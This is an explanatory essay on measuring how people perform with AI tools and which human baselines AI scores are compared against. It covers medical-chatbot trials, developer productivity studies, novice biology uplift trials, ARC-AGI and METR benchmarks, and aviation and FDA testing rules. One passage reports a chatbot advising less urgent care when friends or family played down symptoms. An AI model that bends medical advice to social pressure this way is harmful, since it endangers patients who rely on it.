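Ernest Ryu's work on a problem from 1983 comes close to three of the four conditions. Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried the problem a few times alone without success. When he gave it to ChatGPT, it kept producing incorrect proofs, but he could see which steps were right and fed those back with new prompts. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. By the Shapley calculation, Ryu and ChatGPT each deserve half the credit, since neither had succeeded alone. A novice using the same model would have gotten the same incorrect proofs but couldn't have told which steps to keep.

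## Do ordinary users get the results that experts get?

Unlike Ryu, someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache usually can't tell which parts of its answer are right, so an expert's success with the same software is weak evidence of what that person will get from it. The best evidence on other users comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI system and compare the results.

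### Patients with the right answer on the screen

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written medical scenarios each. Participants chose a level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three groups each talked to a different AI model from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 answers.

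| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 1.45 to 2.13. The two groups did not differ significantly in the level of care they chose. The models themselves were right about the level of care only slightly more than half the time, so even perfect communication between people and models would have led many people to the wrong level of care.

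In the transcripts, a model mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when the researchers gave it the whole scenario. One reason is that users left out information. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

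About half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, and possibly more, still left it out of their answer. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions that participants listed in their answers, 39 per cent were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

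The comparison may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache might panic, or might describe it more carefully.

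Developers often test medical chatbots with simulated patients, which are much cheaper than real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than real people, and they did well on different scenarios. Their results on the level of care only weakly predicted people's results.

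GPT-4o was told to act as if it had no medical knowledge, but it probably still recognised which symptoms were worth mentioning. The simulated patients also varied much less than real people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Thinkingbox-Bench, the test with simulated customers, may have the same weakness. Exam questions were no better as a guide to how users would do. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on licensing-exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right.

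Medical training doesn't remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with an AI model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Getting the most out of an AI system evidently takes a different skill from knowing the subject.

### Expert programmers with unfamiliar tools

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested people with a great deal of the first skill and varying amounts of the second. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each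 one.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and tidying its output. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, perhaps because someone who already knows which line to change has little to gain from a tool that has to work it out. In earlier trials with simpler, artificial programming tasks, AI made people 21 per cent faster in one and 56 per cent faster in another. An average programmer in an unfamiliar project might therefore have gained from the same tools that slowed these experts down. The trial could have understated how useful the tools were for most people,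 although the more common worry is that experts' results overstate it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable, mainly because of the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

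Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take 2 hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 per cent, but if the developer withholds the long task, the trial will show no saving.

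In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in METR's first trial recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. This also happened in the second trial, so METR thinks its second set of estimates is probably too low, but can't say by how much. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

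Company records avoid the problem of volunteers who refuse to work without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but finished output rose by less. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision, which may help explain why a developer can produce code much faster without the company releasing much more software. The study was not a randomised trial, so firms that adopted early may differ from the rest in other ways.

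### Novices in the laboratory and on paper

Biologists and AI companies want to know whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous work, partly because some safety thresholds depend on the user's skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial led by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Both groups worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five laboratory tasks, chosen to model skills that people could misuse.

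Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent.

The trial had so few successes that the success rate with AI could plausibly be anything from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but not against a modest one.

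On written and computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered.

The study was smaller and less tightly controlled. Ten people did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the fact that the novices outperformed them does not mean that the novices had become better biologists.

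The two studies used mostly the same generation of models, so better models do not explain the difference. In a written test, a model can supply the final answer and the user only has to submit it. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices' scores mainly measure how much of the model's ability they managed to use. In the laboratory, a correct instruction helps only someone who can carry it out, and both groups there rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

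The person who writes a test question has already decided what matters and described it in clear technical language. A novice whose experiment has failed must notice what went wrong and describe it, much as participants in Bean and colleagues' study had to decide which symptoms to mention. Novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer.

Wrong answers were common. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing one planning step, which required only a computer, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve people then succeeded at the laboratory work that followed, so the success rate at that stage may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied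 by the original count. Bad advice may have caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill.

The participants with AI seem to have noticed this. Over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Do heavy users do better?

Keen users of AI tools often say that people get disappointing results because they haven't learned to use the tools. METR's first trial seemed to offer some support for this. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, the main AI programming tool in the trial, and that developer worked about 25 per cent faster with AI. The others showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with the tool.

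After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Adding this developer's tasks to the experienced group cut its estimated speedup from about 25 per cent to about zero. A popular explanation of the whole result had started from one developer's data, and even two developers are far too few to settle the matter.

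Even a reliable speedup among heavy users would be hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which would make the tool look more helpful. In a reply that Willison quotes on his blog, one of the METR researchers agreed that users may develop some skills only after hundreds of hours, and said that the study couldn't address this.

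In the biology trial, participants' use of AI ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per person. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used AI more did not do significantly better. But the estimate was imprecise, and struggling participants may have asked for help more often, which would hide any benefit. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. Those who uploaded more images did no better on the same task either.

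Persistence may have mattered a little more. Of all participants in the trial, 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded at this task, a difference that could have been due to chance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference. As with the echolocation courses, the results of people who finish are a poor guide to how everyone who enrols will do.

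The heaviest users of AI are probably missing from METR's second trial, since they were the least willing to work without it. Many of them report very large gains, but METR (2026) warns in its survey of AI use that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. Developers in the first trial, for example, thought they had saved a fifth of their time when they had lost nearly that much. It is therefore still unclear whether heavy users gain far more than typical ones, and no study has yet randomly assigned people to hundreds of hours of practice.

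### Training, interfaces and newer models

The trials provide little evidence on whether short training courses help, because neither had an untrained group for comparison. Everyone in the biology trial had four hours of instruction in using AI before the work began, and METR gave its developers basic training in Cursor. A co-author of the biology trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. The trials could therefore underestimate what people will get from the same model once users have had months to learn and other companies have built better tools around it.

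Bean and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what a better interface could do. Suppose a chatbot asked enough questions to get the whole story and mentioned a relevant condition as often as the models did alone, but users still left out about half of the good suggestions. At most 48 per cent of people would then name a relevant condition, roughly the same as the control group without AI. If the chatbot asked no extra questions but users kept every good suggestion, about 69 per cent would name one. Helping people choose between the answers would therefore achieve more than asking them more questions, though doing both would be better.

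Most of the models in these trials are now out of date.

| Trial | When people took part | Main models or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Medical scenarios | August to October 2024 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Programming, first trial | February to June 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, used in Cursor |
| Laboratory biology | June to August 2025 | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI models such as o3 |
| Written biology | 2025 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others |
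| Programming, second trial | From August 2025 | Various, including Claude Code and Codex |

The figures do not show what people can do with the models of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in the laboratory, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement should help ordinary users more than experts, who already write good prompts.

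In medicine, the models of 2024 named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when given the whole scenario. More medical knowledge could hardly have raised that figure, so on this task a newer model would have to help users mainly by getting better information from them and explaining its answers more clearly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests on ready-made cases do not measure these abilities. It cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, in more than half of the emergencies, advised people to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family played down the symptoms.

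Newer general-purpose models still make this kind of mistake. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the best and most consistent answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. Liu and Jin (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put the same 20 medical questions to three recent chatbots under three user roles, and the share of relevant studies the chatbots found varied with the role. Neither study tested real patients, so neither can show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has closed.

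METR has since tried a design that does not require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. To find out whether the newer model also brings ordinary users closer to experts, researchers would have to give both models to both groups.

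## Which humans should an AI system be compared with?

AI systems that work alone are also usually compared with novices or experts, and changing the comparison group can make an impressive result look mediocre. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in roughly the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that ranking to a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. The same score ranked much lower against other groups.

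| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | below the 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

A client deciding between GPT-4 and a lawyer would have needed the last row, because only people who pass can practise. GPT-4 is long out of date, but anyone who sets a human baseline (the measured human result that an AI score is compared with) still has to choose which people to use and which of their results.

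### Ten strangers and a game without instructions

Both choices are unusually well documented for ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games where GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on its harness. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. (The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports 486 people and 414 candidate games, of which 135 ended up in the test.) Players received about $130 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Around ten people tried each game, and nobody could try the same game twice.

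ARC Prize allowed a single attempt because it wanted to measure how well people learn something new, and a second attempt would partly measure memory. It recruited the public because it claims that the games require no special training. Small panels met several times a week and gave the designers quick feedback on hundreds of candidate games. Players and AI systems got the same information, little more than a list of the available moves.

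These players are not a representative sample of humanity, or even of San Francisco. The sessions took place on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, which suited people who were free on those days, and ARC Prize calls the panels "uncontrolled". It also discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to look for easier ones. Skipping hard games is a sensible way to earn more when each finished game earns $5 and time is limited, though the paper attributes the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the payment scheme. Discarding those sessions moved the human results from typical towards maximum performance.

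### Who can solve 100 per cent of the games?

ARC Prize describes its test as "100% solvable by humans" because it kept a game only if at least two people finished all its levels on their first attempt. The players together solved every game, but no single player solved all 135. The 486 players made 2,893 attempts, or about six each. Even someone with a 90 per cent chance of finishing any given game would have less than one chance in a million of finishing them all.

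The rule also admits games that most people cannot finish. If a share q of the population can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten random players do so is

1 − (1 − q)^10 − 10q(1 − q)^9

A game that half of people can finish passes 98.9 per cent of the time. One that a fifth can finish passes 62.4 per cent of the time, and one that a tenth can finish passes 26.4 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues used a much stricter rule for their exam of easy questions, requiring at least three of four people to answer correctly. A question that half of people can answer would pass that rule only 31 per cent of the time.

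ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games, which it designed to be easier than the private ones. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The second figure slightly understates how well those players did, because at least nine of the 14 completed seven or more of the game's nine levels.

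The previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, shows how many human scores one experiment can produce. Its puzzles show a few grids of coloured squares before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report results from 407 members of the public:

| Human figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
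| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, grouped by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids |
| 62% | The same, including candidate tasks that did not make the final test |

One of the lower figures is a better estimate of how an ordinary person would do, but even those may be too high for the tasks on which ARC Prize scores AI systems, because the designers put tasks that most people found easy into a separate training set. On the other hand, they counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked briefly at a puzzle and skipped it counted as having failed. In ARC-AGI-3, an attempt had to include more than 30 moves, so players who gave up sooner were left out.

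For the original ARC-AGI test, by contrast, the human figures of 97 and 98 per cent were the scores of two individual people, who were probably much better at such puzzles than average. Pooling raises machine scores too. In the first public contest on that test, in 2020, the best program solved 20 per cent of the private tasks, but 49 per cent could be solved by at least one team's program. Comparing the best single program with a pooled human score would have made the machines look less than half as capable as they would if their results were pooled in roughly the same way.

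### From the second-best player to the median

Finishing a game is only part of an AI system's score on ARC-AGI-3. For each level it completes, the system earns

(human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a cap, so a system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained that ARC Prize left out the best player as a possible outlier but still wanted a standard of competent play. It also warned that people and machines were not on the same scale. The human 100 per cent meant that somebody had finished every game, whereas the models' scores of below 1 per cent included the penalty for extra moves. The gap was still enormous, since the models of the time finished very little, but an ordinary player would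 not have scored 100 either.

ARC Prize later changed the baseline because the second-best result could depend on luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. The new baseline is the median number of moves among the players who completed the level. If there is an even number of them, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the higher of the two middle values, so with four players the baseline is the third-lowest number of moves. This change and a slightly higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, and a more lenient baseline does not help a model that cannot complete the level.

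The median is less sensitive to luck, but it still describes only the people who succeeded. In one public game with six levels, two of the twelve players finished. The slower of those two sets the baseline for the last level, and the ten who did not finish have no effect on it. The median player among all twelve completed only two levels. ARC Prize's formula gives later levels more weight, so that player could score at most 14 per cent.

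ARC Prize reports that in September GPT-6 Astra, with the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Its lead over an ordinary visitor to the testing centre was larger than these figures indicate, because the baseline omits everyone who got stuck. The comparison is less informative about the best players, who also beat the median. It also leaves out some kinds of effort, since ARC Prize counts moves in the game but not the computation between them, while its human players had to stop after 30 minutes.

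### Professionals, when they succeed

METR's time horizons use skilled people as the standard. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of self-contained tasks. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore reflects how hard the tasks are for people, and the agent usually finishes them much faster.

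METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. If one professional finishes in two hours and another gives up after five, the task counts as a two-hour task. This matters a great deal because only 286 of the first 558 attempts METR collected on its longer tasks succeeded. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but accepts that counting failures as evidence of longer times would increase the measured lengths. AI systems' horizons would then be longer too. The type of average also affects the measured lengths. METR uses the geometric mean, which is two hours for times of one hour and four hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half.

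Comparing models with faster people would shift the results the opposite way. The same author notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish sooner than METR's professionals. If they took half as long on every task, every model's horizon would halve without any change in the models. METR's professionals also came to each task without background knowledge, like new employees. People who had worked on the same software for years, like the developers in METR's first productivity trial, would often need less time.

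A 50% horizon is not a promise that the agent can take over every shorter task. When METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For users who need more reliability, METR also publishes an 80% horizon. The general formula in METR (2026) is

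p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon, p is the required success rate and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With β at 0.5, it is only seven and a half minutes. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

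Few human times have been measured for the long tasks needed to evaluate the newest models. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it has since warned that estimates of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

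Since people fail too, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing success rates directly. A model's horizon is then the length of the longest tasks on which it is at least as reliable as METR's professionals. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% version over the same period. Comparing a model with a person is fairer than requiring a fixed 80% success rate that the person might not reach. But if many of the professionals failed for irrelevant reasons, the human success rate is too low and models appear to overtake people too soon.

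METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human-designed evaluations the same staff would have found useful.

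### The best of about three experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a much higher standard. It measures how well AI models plan experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each expert was first paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts then attempted each of eight research tasks, and the best attempt on each became the human baseline. Experts and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone.

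The study measures how much computing time each side needs to reach the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, needing 2.3 times less computing time than the expert baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favoured the people, because the model's score averaged six runs per task while the experts' score used the best of about three attempts. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the model's lead over an average expert was probably larger.

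Using the best attempt makes the comparison less precise. With so few experts per task, one brilliant or lucky attempt can set the standard, and a task with two experts has an easier standard than one with five. The conditions also limit what the result shows about real research. The experts could not use AI for the parts they did themselves, although many researchers now would, and every task came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 went from doing better than the experts (1.12) to doing worse (0.54). But the experts had worked with clear scores, so nobody knows how far their results would have fallen without them, and four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

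### Typical adults or the best humans?

Disputes about how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, are partly disputes about which humans to compare AI systems with. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about AGI without drawing on research into human intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues did draw on it in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and tests it with the kinds of tasks that psychologists use to test people.

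*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar group with a more precise way to sample it. AI systems and a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma) would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The researchers chose this group because many real jobs need knowledge that people acquire at school and as adults. Each system would then get a percentile for each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system below the median on any of them would probably struggle with some real work, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum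 is hard to estimate, which is also a problem for TasteVal.

A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties would differ from most people, who are above the median on some faculties and below it on others. If the ten were independent of one another, only about one person in 1,000 would be at or below the median on every one, so nearly everyone would beat the system at something. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share of people at or below the median on all ten would be larger, but still well under half. A system can therefore be better than half of people at each faculty without being better than half of people at all ten.

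*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Google DeepMind framework, compares AI with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing with the writing of adults who are fluent and literate in English. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most cognitive tasks, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Comparing AI with skilled adults can set a far higher standard than comparing it with the median adult. Most adults cannot translate Finnish into Portuguese, so a program could outperform the median adult and still translate too badly for a publisher to use.

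Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an even higher standard in a conversation at Google's developer conference in May 2025. He accepted that matching a typical person would matter a great deal economically, but reserved the term AGI for a system that could do what the human brain has proved capable of, including the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. The argument is that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so its greatest achievements show what its design can do.

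Like "100% solvable by humans", this standard pools the achievements of many people, but here the panel is everyone who has ever lived. No single person has met it, including Einstein, who would have failed the musical part. It is a reasonable test of whether machines still have limits that people as a whole do not. But a system could replace most office workers long before it met this standard, so the standard is a poor way to judge whether machines can do people's jobs.

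Comparing an AI system with the median adult can mislead in the opposite direction, because employers rarely hire a random adult. For practical decisions, it is usually best to compare the system with whoever or whatever would otherwise do the work. A hospital should compare a diagnostic system with its own doctors, and a person with no access to a doctor should compare it with a search engine. Neither decision depends on whether the system counts as AGI.

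### What to report about the people

Readers can choose the right comparison only if a study reports whom it tested and how. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 tests of AI systems that handle pictures and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those 49, one stated a time limit for participants and one stated their screen resolution, although both can affect how well someone reads a picture.

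*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for much more. Evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, as well as any differences between the human test and the AI one. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same statistic as the AI's, evaluators should justify the choice. TasteVal would have to explain why it compares a model's average run with the experts' best, and ARC Prize why its median covers only players who completed the level. Evaluators without a human baseline should say why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgement.

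## Which rules keep exceptional runs from counting as typical?

Reporting standards such as STREAM leave readers to judge whether the people in a test were unusual. Aviation law goes further and rules out designs that depend on unusual people. Section 25.143 of the US airworthiness standards for large airliners, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires that pilots can change smoothly from any flight condition to any other "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", even if an engine suddenly fails. An airliner that only exceptional pilots can control breaks this rule, even if many of them have flown it safely.

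The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces these standards. The FAA's *Human Factors*, a list for manufacturers, names 15 sections of the airliner rules that bar designs needing exceptional pilots, on matters from takeoff to emergency exits. "Exceptional" is hard to define, and section 25.143 gives figures only for strength. A design may require pilots to apply up to 75 pounds of force with both hands to raise or lower the nose for a short time, but no more than 10 pounds for longer periods. Somebody has to judge whether a design demands exceptional skill or alertness.

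The rules also limit how much credit an airliner gets for favorable wind. A headwind shortens the distance it needs to land, but the manufacturer may count no more than half of that wind when calculating the distance, and must count at least one and a half times any tailwind.

### Ordinary passengers and untrained clinic staff

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), everyone on a full airliner with more than 44 seats must be able to get out within 90 seconds, and manufacturers normally have to prove this with a live demonstration. Appendix J of the airliner standards sets out who can take part. At least 40 per cent of the passengers must be female, at least 35 per cent must be over 50, and at least 15 per cent must be both female and over 50. Passengers also carry three life-size dolls in place of infants. The passengers can't include crew members, mechanics, trainers or anyone who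 has taken part in such a demonstration in the past six months. The manufacturer may not rehearse the evacuation or describe it to the participants. The demonstration takes place in near darkness, with bags and blankets in the aisles, and nobody on board knows beforehand which exits will work.

The definition of a representative passenger load has changed. The earlier mix was at least 30 per cent female and 5 per cent over 60 (Federal Register, 1993). For a load of 200, that meant at least ten people over 60, whereas the present rule requires at least 70 over 50. Both versions require people in normal health, which excludes many of those who would find it hardest to escape.

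Appendix J also sets no limit on the number of demonstrations. Suppose the time needed to evacuate a certain airliner follows a bell curve, with an average of 93 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. A single demonstration has a 27 per cent chance of finishing within 90 seconds, but a manufacturer allowed up to three attempts has a 62 per cent chance of passing.

American clinics can let people with no laboratory training run a medical test if the test is simple and the risk of a wrong result is negligible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on how manufacturers can show that a test qualifies. The guidance isn't binding, but it is unusually thorough about keeping experts out of the studies used as evidence.

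The FDA's guidance on CLIA waivers, which allow a medical test to be used at sites without trained laboratory staff, calls for a study with at least nine untrained operators across three or more such sites, all of whom already work there. The FDA encourages manufacturers to pick the least-trained staff these sites are likely to have. The operators get the instructions that will come with the product and no coaching. They can't watch one another or discuss the test, and they fit the testing around their other duties. Where possible, researchers split each patient's sample between an untrained operator and a trained one, who doesn't know the first result.

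The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain why any site dropped out and to report the training of available staff they did not choose. It asks them to test deliberate mistakes as well. If the instructions call for three drops of a liquid, for example, they might try every number from one to six and record which ones give wrong results.

Nine operators are still a small sample. If one clinic worker in ten always misread the result, a study of nine would include no such workers about 39 per cent of the time. The operators also know that somebody will check their work, as the supermarket cashiers did in their speed test. Fitting the tests into a normal working day should reduce the difference between their performance in the study and their usual performance.

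### Briefed pilots and the Hudson River landing

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated whether he could have reached a runway.

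That April, pilots made 20 attempts to do so in an Airbus simulator in Toulouse, each starting just before the engines lost thrust. The investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

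The pilots had received a full briefing, so they could turn towards an airport at once. Sullenberger first had to work out how much thrust he had lost and decide what to do. One run towards runway 13 included a 35-second delay to allow for this, and that landing failed.

MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely to LaGuardia. CBS News reported that he would have "barely" made it, and only if he had turned back immediately. Airbus called a return "technically feasible" but agreed with the decision to land on the river. The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

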